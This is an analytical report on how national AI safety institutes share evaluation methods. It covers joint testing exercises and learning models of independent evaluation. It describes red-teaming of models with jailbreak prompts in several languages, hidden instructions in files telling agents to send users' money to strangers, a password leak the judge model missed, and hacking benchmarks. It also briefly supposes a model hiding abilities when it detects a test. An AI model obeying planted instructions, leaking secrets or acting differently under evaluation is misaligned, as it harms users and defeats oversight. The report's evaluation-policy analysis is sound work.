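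CAISI wrote in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that the preliminary consensus from San Diego reflected many of its own efforts, including this draft. The consensus may also have influenced the draft, since the meeting took place some weeks before the draft came out. The Network also took material from other members, referring to UK AISI's protocol for the three-way split of questions and to a Singaporean starter kit for testing applications.

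A fault in the American draft could therefore reach all ten members through written guidance, without any exchange of staff. The Network's bibliography still lists NIST AI 800-2 as an initial public draft, so NIST may yet change text that the international guidance relies on. NIST is also taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft about uplift studies, one of the subjects the Network left out. If the Network covers uplift later, that draft will be an obvious starting point.

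### A shared pool of people

Institutes can also be alike because they employ similar people. Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, argue that several overlapping groups have merged into one epistemic community. Its founding ideas come from effective altruism (a movement concerned with doing the most good), longtermism (which gives great weight to the distant future) and research on threats to human survival. Ahmed and colleagues trace how the community forms and maintains its shared beliefs in four settings: web forums and career advice, forecasting, AI safety research, and prize competitions. Members have spread through companies, universities and policy organisations.

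The study defines an epistemic community by its shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge, a looser test than Haas's four elements. Government institutes are not one of its four settings, so it is only indirect evidence about evaluators. It does suggest how two institutes could come to worry about the same dangers without any contact. If their staff read the same forums and took the same career advice, they may have had similar ideas of what counts as a serious risk before they applied for the job. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* makes the related criticism that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual world and may have lost some of academia's strengths in the process.

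The literature behind the Network's guidance is also fairly concentrated. Cozmin Ududec is an author of at least seven of the 27 works in the guidance's bibliography, and Allaire, the creator of Inspect, is an author of three. Some overlap in authorship is natural in a young field, but an official who reads five of these works may think they offer five separate opinions.

Governments have to compete for such experts. Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, cite a payroll company's figure that pay for AI safety and alignment specialists has risen by 45% since 2023. They doubt that ordinary German public salaries will attract the best. An institute that can pay enough to recruit from this market will probably hire people with backgrounds like those at UK AISI, while one that can't may rely more on existing civil servants. The German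 institute is starting by drawing on the federal cybersecurity office and the federal regulator for telecommunications and energy networks. Their staff are likely to bring different habits, and perhaps less experience of testing advanced models.

Having similar people and having similar methods are separate problems. *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (Messeri and Crockett, 2024) is about scientists who use AI tools, but its distinction is useful for evaluators too. Messeri and Crockett told Scientific American that a "monoculture of knowing" arises when researchers favour the questions their tools can answer, and a "monoculture of the knower" arises when AI tools, which reflect one particular standpoint, replace people who had many. People with different backgrounds are more likely to notice one another's false assumptions.

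Among evaluators, the first problem would arise if institutes mostly tested abilities that Inspect or a judge model can score easily. The Network warns that automation can push evaluators towards abilities that are easy for a machine to score. The second problem would arise if institutes built separate tests but their staff all had the same idea of which dangers matter.

An exchange can ease one of these problems and worsen the other. A German cybersecurity official who joined UK AISI would add a different background to the team, but might well take UK AISI's methods back to Berlin. If both institutes had hired from the same laboratory, the visitor would bring less new knowledge, but could still teach a practical skill the host lacked.

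### Different powers and different dangers

Institutes that share tools may still use them for different purposes. In October 2024, *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) grouped the British, American and Japanese bodies together. All three were technical government institutions with a clear focus on the safety of advanced AI, no regulatory powers, and evaluations at the centre of their work. The American body in particular has changed since then.

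According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the American body now concentrates on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It also examines rival countries' AI systems for hidden weaknesses and foreign influence. In one test of a Chinese model, NIST reported a "CCP alignment score", where CCP means the Chinese Communist Party. Few other institutes would have a political reason to prioritize that measurement.

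The American body must also oppose foreign regulation it considers burdensome and work for American dominance of international standards. A foreign institute that took in an American expert might reasonably wonder whether a proposed test was the best available or the one that best served American interests. British experts could face similar suspicion, since Britain also gains influence when others adopt its tools.

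UK AISI's access to models depends partly on the US government, as well as on companies' goodwill. In September 2026 the White House asked leading companies to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that access returned after 17 days. Until then, British testers could not check the American findings on the new models, however separate their methods were.

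The EU AI Office is a regulator, and evaluation is only one of its tasks. Companies can dispute a regulator's findings, so the office has more reason than UK AISI to prefer tests it can document and defend over quick experiments. It also influences how companies do their own testing. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to be reproducible and to show that their results hold both inside the test and in the outside world.

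Japan set up its institute in February 2024, after leading a G7 effort to agree on principles for AI. Araujo and colleagues describe the institute's work on standards as light-touch, like the American institute's at the time. Japanese staff might be able to use a British or American procedure with little change, but the EU office would have to check whether it fitted the office's legal duties.

Singapore's institute grew out of an existing research centre, the Digital Trust Centre, and Singapore has put much of its effort into the applications people use. *SG AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Key Observations* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, describes an exercise in which more than 80 participants from 14 Asian countries tried to make AI applications leak data. Simple prompts could be enough to cause a leak, and applications sometimes behaved differently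 from one language to another. An institute that tested only in English, or only the underlying model, could easily miss both problems.

Germany's institute is the newest of the six. The government decided in June 2026 to establish it and formally announced it at the end of August. Its first task seems to be the cybersecurity risks of advanced models. Germany used UK AISI as one of its examples, and proposals for a wider remit would add chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks as well as loss of control over AI, much as in Britain. But although the institute has no regulatory role, both agencies at its core have enforcement powers. Pralle and colleagues warn that companies may hold back confidential information if they fear that a regulator could use it against them.

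These differences in mandate protect governments against some failures more than others. Singapore may find a language problem that CAISI wasn't looking for. They help less in cybersecurity, which Britain, the United States and Germany all treat as a priority. If all three used the same flawed hacking test, their different mandates would not help them notice the flaw.

### The case for and against common methods

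The most practical argument for common methods is that they help governments compare results. If one institute reports that a model solved 30% of its tasks and another reports 60% for the same model, a minister cannot tell whether the second institute is better at elicitation or just chose easier tasks. UK AISI expects shared guidance to make such comparisons easier. Common software also saves new institutes from building everything themselves, and a tool with many users has more people to find its bugs. Inspect has had more than 240 contributors.

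Companies would benefit too. Marta Granados Hernández, writing for CEPA, a Washington think tank, warned in August 2026 that competing national standards could leave companies facing a patchwork of overlapping tests. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* (2026), published on the OECD's AI policy site, adds that standardised evaluations would make it cheaper to operate across borders and easier for new companies to enter the market. These points are reasonable, but some of their supporters have a stake in the outcome. Granados Hernández held a fellowship in Google's public policy programme, and the institutes test Google's models.

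Cavanaugh and Camilleri want Inspect to become the standard for public bodies, non-profits, testing firms and AI companies. They openly say this would benefit Britain, because UK AISI would keep shaping the field and British firms could hire people already trained on the software. Another government might accept Inspect because it works well but still not want its testers to depend on decisions made in London.

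The main argument against common methods is that independent checks are already rare. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) examined ten papers on making AI systems behave as people intend and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its central claim. Only one person coded the papers, and with such a small sample, the true share citing such a check could be as high as about 28%. Even so, a field with so little outside checking would lose a lot if its government testers also came to use the same methods.

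Granados Hernández reports that Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the British institute, doubts that any single outside evaluator could set global standards. Different dangers call for different expertise. METR specialises in testing whether a model could copy itself and act on its own, while Apollo Research looks for deception. Even the roadmap on the OECD's site, which favours standardisation, recommends that governments balance it against local languages, cultures and uses.

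The two sides conflict less than they seem to, because evaluators can share some parts of a method without sharing others. Common rules for logs and reports reduce the institutes' independence only slightly and make it easier to explain why two results differ. Common test questions reduce it more, since all the institutes would then overlook whatever the questions don't cover. Scoring is the hardest case. The Network is right that one set of scoring rules makes models easier to compare, but if every institute used the same judge model to apply those rules, they would all repeat its mistakes.

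The worry about conflicting demands on companies mostly concerns access and paperwork. A company that has already given two institutes access to its model has little extra work if one runs PortBench and the other runs its own private test. It would have more to do if the results disagreed, because someone would have to find out which was right. That work would be worthwhile for a government deciding whether to trust the model.

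## What happened when institutes tested the same AI models together?

Members of the Network have published three joint testing exercises, from November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. These are the closest thing to direct evidence of how government evaluators influence each other's work. They were not staff exchanges, because the evaluators stayed with their own employers and compared code, logs and scores, but they can still show whether working together exposes mistakes and whether it leads the institutes to test in the same way.

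### November 2024: one model and three scores

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama-3.1 405B, an openly available model from Meta, on three public benchmarks. Their technical staff met every week, and other members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes gave input. The network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* acknowledges that two of the benchmarks were probably too easy to show differences between good models. The institutes used them anyway because they wanted to learn how to run tests together, not to discover anything new about the model.

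One of the benchmarks, GSM8K, consists of school maths word problems. All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The American institute measured 96.4% correct answers, the British 94.8% and the Singaporean 89.9%. The three teams then shared their code and logs and read the model's answers together. They traced the differences to the token limits and to the code that extracts the final answer from the model's text. After the corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

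Working alone, Singapore would have had little reason to doubt its score of almost 90% unless it had checked Meta's own figure. The comparison exposed the problem because the three set-ups differed. If all three institutes had used Singapore's code and limits, they would probably have agreed on a score that was too low.

On the second benchmark, a reading test that includes questions with no answer, the institutes deliberately wrote different prompts. The American team spent extra time refining detailed instructions and got a score of 82.7. Singapore and the UK gave basic instructions and got 77.5 and 73.3. The institutes published all three scores. None was a mistake, but a reader who saw only one would not know how much it depended on the prompt.

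Only the American institute ran the third benchmark, which covers 14 languages. The model did much worse in Yoruba and Swahili than in English. Members discussing the results pointed out that all the worked examples had been in English and that native speakers could help make the test fairer.

### February 2025: ten languages and one platform

In the next exercise, Singapore and Japan led a multilingual strand. Singapore tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, with up to about 700 prompts in each of ten languages. Some prompts asked for help with crimes, piracy or finding private information. Others were designed to trick the model into ignoring its rules, and some were harmless. A third AI model graded the answers, and people from the institutes, including native speakers, then checked the answers in languages they knew.

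*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the human reviewers found, on average, 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, and sometimes much weaker. In Japan's own analysis, attempts to trick one of the models succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% of the time in English. But both models protected privacy less well in English than in other languages. An institute that tested only in English would have missed both differences.

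The judge model disagreed with the reviewers in 18.9% of cases in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. It often accepted answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful details. In one French test, the model being tested had to keep the password "Delta012" secret. It replied that it could not reveal the password but could say that it was not "Delta012", and the judge model counted the password as still secret.

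The overall disagreement rate understates the problem. In one Japanese sample of 400 answers from each model, the reviewers found 81 unacceptable answers from the first model and 30 from the second. An institute that relied on this judge model would have missed 40 of the 81 and 19 of the 30.

The reviewers also brought local knowledge. Canadian staff noticed that a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer tested piracy in Canada, where the poem's copyright expired in 2016. But most languages had only a few reviewers, and French and English reviewers sometimes judged very similar answers differently. Reviewers could also see which model had written an answer and what the judge model had decided. Japan suggested hiding this information because it could influence their judgments.

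The UK led the second strand, on cybersecurity. It tested Mistral Large on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, and on an internal French benchmark of 13,000 prompts, with ten attempts at each. Japan and South Korea supplied translations. This time the members agreed on the prompts in advance and used Inspect for both benchmarks. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that this made the results faster to review and meant the members didn't have to reconcile different set-ups.

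That work had exposed the faults in November. Having one set-up and one institute run the main tests was efficient, but it brought the members a step closer to a monoculture. A bug in the code could affect every score without producing any disagreement. Several members read the logs and could still find a bug that way, but they would have no differences between scores to help them work out where to look.

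### July 2025: can AI agents be trusted with tools?

The third exercise was the largest, with nine members: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the UK. The United States did not take part. AISI writes that the participants came together "to align their approaches to agentic evaluations", meaning tests of AI models that act through tools such as email or a web browser. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK another on cybersecurity.

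In Singapore's strand, two models each attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu. Their tools were simulated. In some tasks the user asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport. In others the request was innocent, but a file or web page contained a hidden instruction, such as to send the user's money to a stranger. The remaining requests were innocent but easy to handle carelessly, such as a request to post a list of tweets when one of them contained a password.

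In *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the larger, closed model passed between 33% and 57% of the tasks depending on the language, and averaged about 46%. The smaller, open model passed between 14% and 35%, and averaged about 23%. Each model attempted each task once in each language, so small differences between languages mean little.

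An agent could fail a task without doing harm, either by refusing an innocent request or by being unable to carry it out. In English, about 30% of innocent tasks failed for technical reasons. Passes could be misleading too. Canadian staff found that the smaller model passed more of the tasks with innocent users in Farsi than in English, including tasks with hidden instructions. They also saw many more tool failures in Farsi, and concluded that the model was less able to do what the hidden instructions asked, not more cautious, as the pass rates alone could easily have suggested. They expected models to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable in it.

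Two AI models scored every run, and human reviewers again checked their judgments. The institutes now kept the models' scores on a separate sheet so that they would not influence the reviewers. They made this change after feedback on the February exercise, a clear case of the institutes learning from each other. Depending on the language, the more accurate judge model disagreed with the reviewers on 15% to 36% of tasks, and the other on 23% to 41%. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The judge models were usually too lenient. In one task, a user told the agent to move money out of stolen accounts, and both models treated the request as innocent.

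The institutes did not always analyse the results in the same way, and their figures from the same exercise differ slightly. Canada reports a pass rate of 57.1% for the larger model in English, South Korea 59.5% and France 60%. Some may have left out runs that nobody could score.

France and South Korea also tried variations. The standard prompt had each judge model identify the type of task before scoring it. French staff pointed out that the testers already knew this, and wrote a prompt with questions only about what the agent had done and whether its tools had failed. They tried it on another model as a proof of concept. Seah and colleagues do not report whether it made the scores more accurate.

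South Korea tested the effect of temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. It ran the larger model five times at each of 11 temperatures and found no significant effect on safety. It also tested six other models and found that larger versions were generally safer than smaller versions of the same model, except on the fraud tasks. Korean staff suspected that the judge models had scored some of the fraud runs wrongly. They could not rule this out because those runs had been scored only by judge models, a practice carried over from the shared method.

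### July 2025: the hacking tests

In the cybersecurity strand, the UK, Australia and the EU AI Office tested two open models, which Seah and colleagues call Model E and Model F. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) confirms that the EU office was one of the three testers. Staff from Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped analyse the results. The models attempted the 40 challenges in the Cybench benchmark and 79 easier ones from another benchmark, Intercode. In each challenge, the agent has to find a hidden piece of text by breaking into a system or cracking a code.

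The three institutes started with the same tools, ten attempts at each challenge and a limit of 2.5 million tokens, then changed one setting at a time. The choice of benchmark affected the results far more than any setting did. In one set of runs, Model E solved about 67% of Intercode but only 10% of Cybench, and Model F solved about 57% of Intercode and 8% of Cybench.

Changing the prompts had no significant effect once the analysts allowed for the other differences. Two attempts to make the agents reason more carefully slightly lowered the average scores. Removing one of the agents' main tools made little difference because they usually found another way to do the same thing, though they used many more tokens.

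Model E's average score on Intercode fell by about 39% as the temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15, while Model F's results hardly changed. This may be because Model F had other settings that limited how random its output could be. The report's summary of key findings swaps the two models. This mistake doesn't affect the data, but it was published even though staff from nine participating bodies had a chance to read the report first.

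Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million brought almost no extra successes. Model E reached the lower limit in 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, but it was mostly repeating itself and did no better with the higher one. Model F tended to give up early. Seah and colleagues warn that more capable models could make better use of the extra tokens. UK AISI has since reported that raising the limit changes how capable newer models appear, so an institute that adopted the 2025 limit as a rule would now risk underrating them.

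Software faults were harder to see in the scores. A search of the Intercode logs for typical error messages found signs of a fault in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. The search was crude, and an agent could often have solved the challenge in another way. But one challenge told the agents to open "encrypt.txt" when the file was actually named "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. In another, both models failed all ten attempts, probably because the test machine could not download a file that opened in an ordinary web browser.

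If each institute had run that last challenge separately with the same set-up, all three would have made the same error of reporting that the models could not solve it. The evaluators found the faults by reading logs. One careful institute could have done this alone, but working together gave them more people to do it.

The shared set-up also included American choices, although the United States took no part in the exercise. The institutes ran CAISI's version of Cybench, and the agents that came with it, in Britain's Inspect. Changing one setting at a time was a good way to find out which settings mattered, but it could not reveal flaws in the parts that stayed the same. The November pilot had tested less, but with more independent set-ups.

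### Who designed the tests and who ran them

The institutes contributed in different ways, so they probably learned different things. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) classified each member's role in each exercise. This gave 29 records, covering ten members in three exercises, except the United States in the third.

Adan and colleagues argue that taking part in an evaluation is different from having authority over it. Their framework asks about four things:

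- Power: who decides what to test and how (design authority), and who controls the computers, data, funding and access to models (infrastructure authority)
- Access: on what terms, and for how long, an evaluator can use those resources
- Adequacy: whether the test is rigorous enough and suits the place it is meant to inform
- Independence: whether the evaluator could choose what to test, run it, publish the results and carry on without anyone else's approval

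They also divide design authority into framework authority, which means deciding what counts as harm and how to score it, and content authority, which means adding tasks or languages within rules that others have set.

This table gives their totals. "Designed" means the institute led the exercise or one of its strands, or added something new to the design, such as tasks, scoring prompts or its own variations.

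| Institute | Exercises led | Exercises in which it ran models | Exercises designed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United States | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Japan | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Australia | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| France | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| South Korea | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| EU AI Office | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Canada | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kenya | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Every institute that led an exercise also ran models in it. Singapore and the UK did both in every exercise, so they had the most practice at finding out why a test went wrong. If elicitation depends partly on tacit knowledge, as the laser and sapphire studies suggest, their staff will have learned things that the others could not get from a spreadsheet of finished answers. Unusually, the EU AI Office ran tests without a recorded part in designing them.

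Kenya's role changed more than most. In February 2025 its staff reviewed answers in Kiswahili and wrote the analysis for that language. In July they also wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and the tools those tasks needed. Other institutes translated the tasks, so a Kenyan view of fraud became a small part of the test in every language. In the Hindi version, Singapore's staff replaced M-Pesa, Kenya's mobile money service, with Airtel Money.

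But Singapore ran the Kenyan tasks on Moonshot and scored them with its own instruments. In the framework's terms, Kenya had gained content authority but not framework or infrastructure authority. Nothing on record shows that Kenya could have rerun the tasks on another model after the exercise. Adan and colleagues call this arrangement "extractive collaboration", in which an evaluator contributes labour, data or limited design work to a test that others control.

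### How much the documents can show

The evidence does not fully support that label. The documents do not show whether Kenya asked to run models and was turned down, had no suitable computers, or preferred to spend its time on the tasks. Canada, a wealthy country, has no recorded model runs either. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that both countries may have chosen to specialise, and that reports may describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's.

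Seven of the 29 records also don't show what the institute did, because the account of the November pilot names only its three leaders. The evidence that Kenya's role changed therefore comes from only two exercises. The sources disagree about who led the July 2025 exercise. Seah and colleagues name Singapore and the UK, and Adan and colleagues accordingly list Japan as a contributor that ran no models. But *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), by the International Network of Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and published on the Australian government's website, names Japan as a third leader. If that is right, Japan's totals in the table should change.

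Each category can also cover different kinds of work. France and Kenya both count as having contributed new tasks in July, but France's 13 tasks came from AgentDojo, an existing public benchmark, while Kenya wrote its own. Three researchers classified the African projects in the study separately and then resolved their disagreements by discussion, but they don't report how often they initially agreed, so readers cannot tell how many classifications were hard to decide.

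Adan and colleagues also suggest that the judge models did worst in the languages of the participants with the least control. This fits Kiswahili in July 2025 but not Hindi, which Singapore's own staff reviewed. It also doesn't fit the February exercise, which Japan helped lead, because the largest disagreement there was in Japanese. A shortage of training data may explain more of the pattern, though not the Japanese result.

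Despite these objections, the reports clearly show that some institutes ran models and others worked on the results, though they do not show why. Official lists of participants do not show this division, so a government that read only the list could believe its institute had learned to test AI agents when its staff had mainly translated prompts and reviewed answers. Adan and colleagues plan to interview participants, which may reveal how the institutes divided the work and whether anyone had wanted a different role.

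## When does contact between evaluators improve their joint result?

In the joint testing exercises, contact helped the institutes find mistakes but also left them with more methods in common. Staff exchanges could easily do the same. Simple arithmetic shows when the gain in skill outweighs the loss of variety, and researchers have built more detailed models of how groups learn.

### Three institutes and one missed danger

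Suppose three institutes test the same AI model for dangerous traits, and each institute misses any given trait with probability p. On a share c of the traits, all three use the same method and so succeed or fail together. On the rest they use different methods, and whether one institute fails has no bearing on whether the others do. The chance that all three miss a trait is:

cp + (1 − c)p³

The first term covers the traits that the institutes test with a shared method, where three tests reveal no more than one would. The second covers the other traits, which all three institutes would have to miss separately.

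Suppose three institutes share no methods and each misses 20% of traits. All three then miss the same trait only 0.8% of the time. If staff exchanges halve each institute's miss rate to 10% but leave all three using the same method on half the traits, the joint miss rate rises to about 5%. Each institute's own results still improve, so a manager who looked only at those would call the exchange a success.

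If three weak institutes each miss half of all traits, their joint miss rate is 12.5%. If exchanges cut each institute's miss rate to 20%, with the same increase in shared methods, the joint rate falls to 10.4%.

The weak institutes gain partly because they have less to lose. Their three separate tests all fail one time in eight, compared with one time in 125 for the capable institutes. They also have more to learn, and in this example they need to learn a lot to gain from exchanges. If exchanges had only halved each weak institute's miss rate, as they did for the capable institutes, the joint miss rate would have risen slightly.

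| Institutes | Each institute's miss rate | Share of traits with a common method | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable | 20% → 10% | 0% → 50% | 0.8% → 5.1% |
| Weak, large improvement | 50% → 20% | 0% → 50% | 12.5% → 10.4% |
| Weak, smaller improvement | 50% → 25% | 0% → 50% | 12.5% → 13.3% |
| Capable, already similar | 20% → 10% | 30% → 50% | 6.6% → 5.1% |

With the improvements in the first two rows, an exchange would improve the capable institutes' joint result only if they ended up sharing methods on less than about 7% of traits. For the weak institutes, the limit is about 61%.

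The last row is probably closer to real institutes, several of which already use Inspect and similar written guidance. If capable institutes start with a common method for 30% of traits, their joint miss rate is already about eight times what fully separate tests would give. In that case, an exchange that halves each institute's miss rate and raises the shared portion to 50% lowers the joint miss rate. Nobody has measured p or c for government evaluators, and a government would need to know both before it could use the formula to tell whether a particular exchange would help.

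### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts a danger as caught if any one institute finds it, which is reasonable if that institute warns the others and they believe the warning. A government that trusts only its own institute should care about p alone, so it benefits from any exchange that makes its own testers better.

The formula also assumes that different methods fail independently. But errors can be correlated even when institutes share no code. The institutes might all lack an expert in a certain branch of biology, for example, or a model might hide an ability whenever it detects a test. The true joint miss rate is therefore probably higher than the formula gives, both before and after an exchange.

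Contact that leads institutes to share methods can, however, make a false alarm less likely. If three independent institutes each wrongly report a given harmless trait as dangerous 5% of the time, at least one of them will do so about 14% of the time. If they share a method on half the traits, this falls to just under 10%. Ministers may stop listening to institutes that often raise false alarms.

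The formula leaves out the benefit of comparable results and the money that institutes save by not building everything three times. They could spend that money on more tests, which would lower p. The formula also weights every trait equally, though sharing a method for testing cyberattacks could matter far more than sharing ten minor traits.

Finally, p and c are fixed numbers here, while real institutes keep learning and copying. Models of group learning follow that process over time.

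### How fast a newcomer should fit in

March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, simulated an organisation of 50 people with a set of official beliefs, which he called its code. The beliefs are about 30 features of the world, each with two possible states, that nobody can observe directly. In each round, people adopt some of the code's beliefs, and the code shifts towards the majority view among people whose beliefs are more accurate than the code's. Eventually everyone believes the same things, including some that are false, and learning stops.

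The organisation ended up knowing the most when it learned quickly from its people and they learned slowly from it. People who adopted the official beliefs at once became more accurate, because those beliefs were usually better than their own. But the organisation could improve the official beliefs only by learning from people who disagreed with them. A mixture of fast and slow learners did better than a group who all learned at the same moderate speed.

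March then let people leave at random and replaced them with newcomers who had random beliefs. On average, the newcomers knew less than the people they replaced. Yet where people adopted the official beliefs quickly, moderate turnover improved those beliefs, because a few newcomers happened to be right where the official beliefs were wrong. Where people learned slowly, turnover only did harm. *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, a later extension of the simulation, also found that a low level of turnover helped and made up for overly fast socialisation.

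Turnover mattered most when the world kept changing. In March's model, each feature of the world had a 2% chance of switching in every round. Without newcomers, the code became more accurate for a while and then got worse until it was no better than guessing. When each person had a 10% chance of being replaced in each round, the code stayed moderately accurate. AI evaluators are in a similar position, because a test that suited last year's models may be too easy or too short for this year's.

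In this model, a staff exchange is a small amount of turnover. The visitor is a newcomer who is useful while they still disagree with the host about something. An institute that wanted to learn from a visitor would therefore avoid training them too thoroughly in the first month. It would also avoid choosing someone who already worked the same way, since March noted that recruits close to the current code would bring much less of the benefit. The model has no home institute, so it doesn't cover what visitors do when they return.

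Visitors may have little reason to resist adopting the host's methods. In March's simulation, fast learners gained individually from having slow learners around, but not the other way round. A visitor who adopts the methods quickly will probably find the work easier and get a better reference, while the host loses a source of new ideas.

The main weakness in applying this model to AI testing is the assumption that the code can identify which people are more accurate than it is. An institute usually doesn't know this about its visitors. It might learn from the most confident visitor, or the one from the best-known institute, and adopt their mistakes along with their skills.

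March also argued that several independent projects will probably do worse on average than one coordinated effort, but their results vary more, so one of them may do exceptionally well. He was thinking of organisations competing for first place. The three institutes above don't compete in that way, but the argument still applies to their search for hidden dangers, because only one of them has to find a danger, provided that it tells the others.

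### How many links there should be

In March's model, people learned only through the organisation. In later models, they learned directly from each other, which made it possible to compare groups with many links between members and groups with few.

Lazer and Friedman (2007) simulated people looking for good solutions to a complex problem. Each person copied a contact who was doing better or, if no contact was, tried a small change to their own solution. Groups with many links improved faster at first because good solutions spread quickly. But they often settled on a merely decent solution, while groups with fewer links kept exploring and did better in the long run. A staff exchange adds a link that carries a complete way of working. A host that copied UK AISI's whole testing set-up after a visit would be acting much like these simulated people.

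In Zollman's (2007) model, scientists share results rather than solutions. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) explains the model with doctors who all use an old drug with a known success rate when a new one appears. Each doctor prescribes whichever drug they think is better, then updates that belief using their own results and those of their contacts. The new drug is slightly better, but the doctors learn about it only while at least one of them is prescribing it.

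Zollman compared networks in which everyone shared results with everyone else and networks in which each person had only two contacts. The fully connected groups agreed sooner but were more often wrong. An unlucky run of results with the new drug could lead every doctor to abandon it at once, and then nobody would collect the evidence needed to correct the mistake. In a sparse network, some doctors wouldn't have heard about those results and would have kept using the drug.

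AI evaluators could make the same mistake with a new elicitation method. If the first institute to try it got poor results by chance and immediately told all the others, they might all drop it. In this model, staff exchanges carry results between institutes, so each additional exchange makes agreement faster and a shared mistake more likely.

In 2010 Zollman found that a group needs variety only for a time. Stubborn people, who start with strong opinions, can provide it, just as sparse contact can. But people who were both stubborn and poorly connected sometimes failed to agree. For institutes, this would mean that a visitor with strong views is more useful where contact is frequent, because everyone will eventually see enough evidence to settle the argument.

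### How narrow the conditions are

Rosenstock and colleagues reran Zollman's model with a much wider range of values. In his model, the old option succeeded 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%. With ten people who each made 1,000 trials per round, the advantage of having few links fell below two percentage points when the new option succeeded 51% of the time, and disappeared at 52.5%. The better option was then easy enough to recognise that nearly every group found it, and having fewer links only slowed them down.

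Large groups also had little reason to limit contact. With 100 people and Zollman's original success rates, fully connected groups reached the right answer 99.12% of the time, after 20 rounds on average. Groups in which each person had two contacts always reached it, but took 1,977 rounds.

Sparse contact therefore helped only when the problem was hard, with few researchers, little new data in each round, and two options that were nearly equally good. Government evaluators meet some of these conditions. The Network has ten members, and a long hacking test is expensive enough that UK AISI and CAISI gave Kimi K3 only ten attempts. The difference between methods varies by test. In the joint exercises, the choice of prompt clearly affected scores on a reading test but not on the hacking tests.

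Even where the conditions hold, Rosenstock and colleagues think there are better remedies than ignoring good data. A group can require a minimum amount of evidence before rejecting a theory, or have some members keep testing the less popular one. Institutes could do both while exchanging staff. For example, they might agree that no one drops an elicitation method until at least two institutes have tried it on several models.

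More contact can also protect a group. Rosenstock and colleagues cite work by Holman and Bruner in which some members of the network were biased and wanted only to persuade the others. Well-connected groups resisted them better. Institutes that depend on companies for access, and sometimes for information about how a model works, might benefit from that protection.

Rosenstock and colleagues also warn that nobody knows which real communities, if any, these models describe. They treat the models as accounts of what could happen. Such an account may justify looking for the same effect in practice, but it doesn't show that the effect occurs.

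### A few links between separate groups

Most staff at an institute talk mainly to colleagues in the same building. *Exploration and Exploitation in Complex Networks* (Fang, Lee and Schilling, 2006) extended March's simulation so that people could learn directly from one another. The version published in 2010 divided the organisation into small groups and varied the number of links between them. The organisation learned best when the groups were nearly separate but had a few links. Good ideas could not spread between groups without links, but many links made the groups alike before they had found out which ideas were best.

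A secondment fits this model better than it fits the others, since it connects one person in a close-knit group with another such group. The model implies that a few exchanges would work better than a constant flow of staff in every direction. But its groups have no other contact, while real institutes already share software, guidance and meetings, so they may have more than the best number of links before any secondment starts.

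Experiments with people have given mixed results. Mason and Watts (2012) had groups of 16 people search online for the best spot on a hidden landscape, and each person could see what their contacts had found. The landscape was supposed to favour poorly connected groups, but the well-connected groups did better. The simulations failed to predict this partly because real people don't follow a fixed rule for when to copy and when to explore. Their choices depended in part on the network they were in.

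An earlier experiment by Mason, Jones and Goldstone (2008) had suggested the opposite. Rosenstock and colleagues note that its less connected groups seemed to do better on the harder searches. This fits their own finding that the network matters mainly when the problem is difficult.

Part of the disagreement may come from counting different things as exploration. *Facts and Figuring* (Shore, Bernstein and Lazer, 2015) also used groups of 16, but gave them a complex problem that required both facts and a theory to explain them. In tightly clustered networks, where a person's contacts also talk to each other, people gathered more varied information but came up with less varied theories.

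Evaluators need both kinds of variety. Reading logs together is a search for facts, so close contact should help, as it did when staff traced failed hacking attempts to a misnamed file. Deciding which dangers to test for is closer to forming a theory. A visitor could help read a host's logs with little risk to the institutes' independence, but helping to choose the next year's tests would put that independence at greater risk. These experiments were all short and used volunteers who had no careers or national interests to protect, so they are weak evidence about institutes.

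### Sharing logs or sharing verdicts

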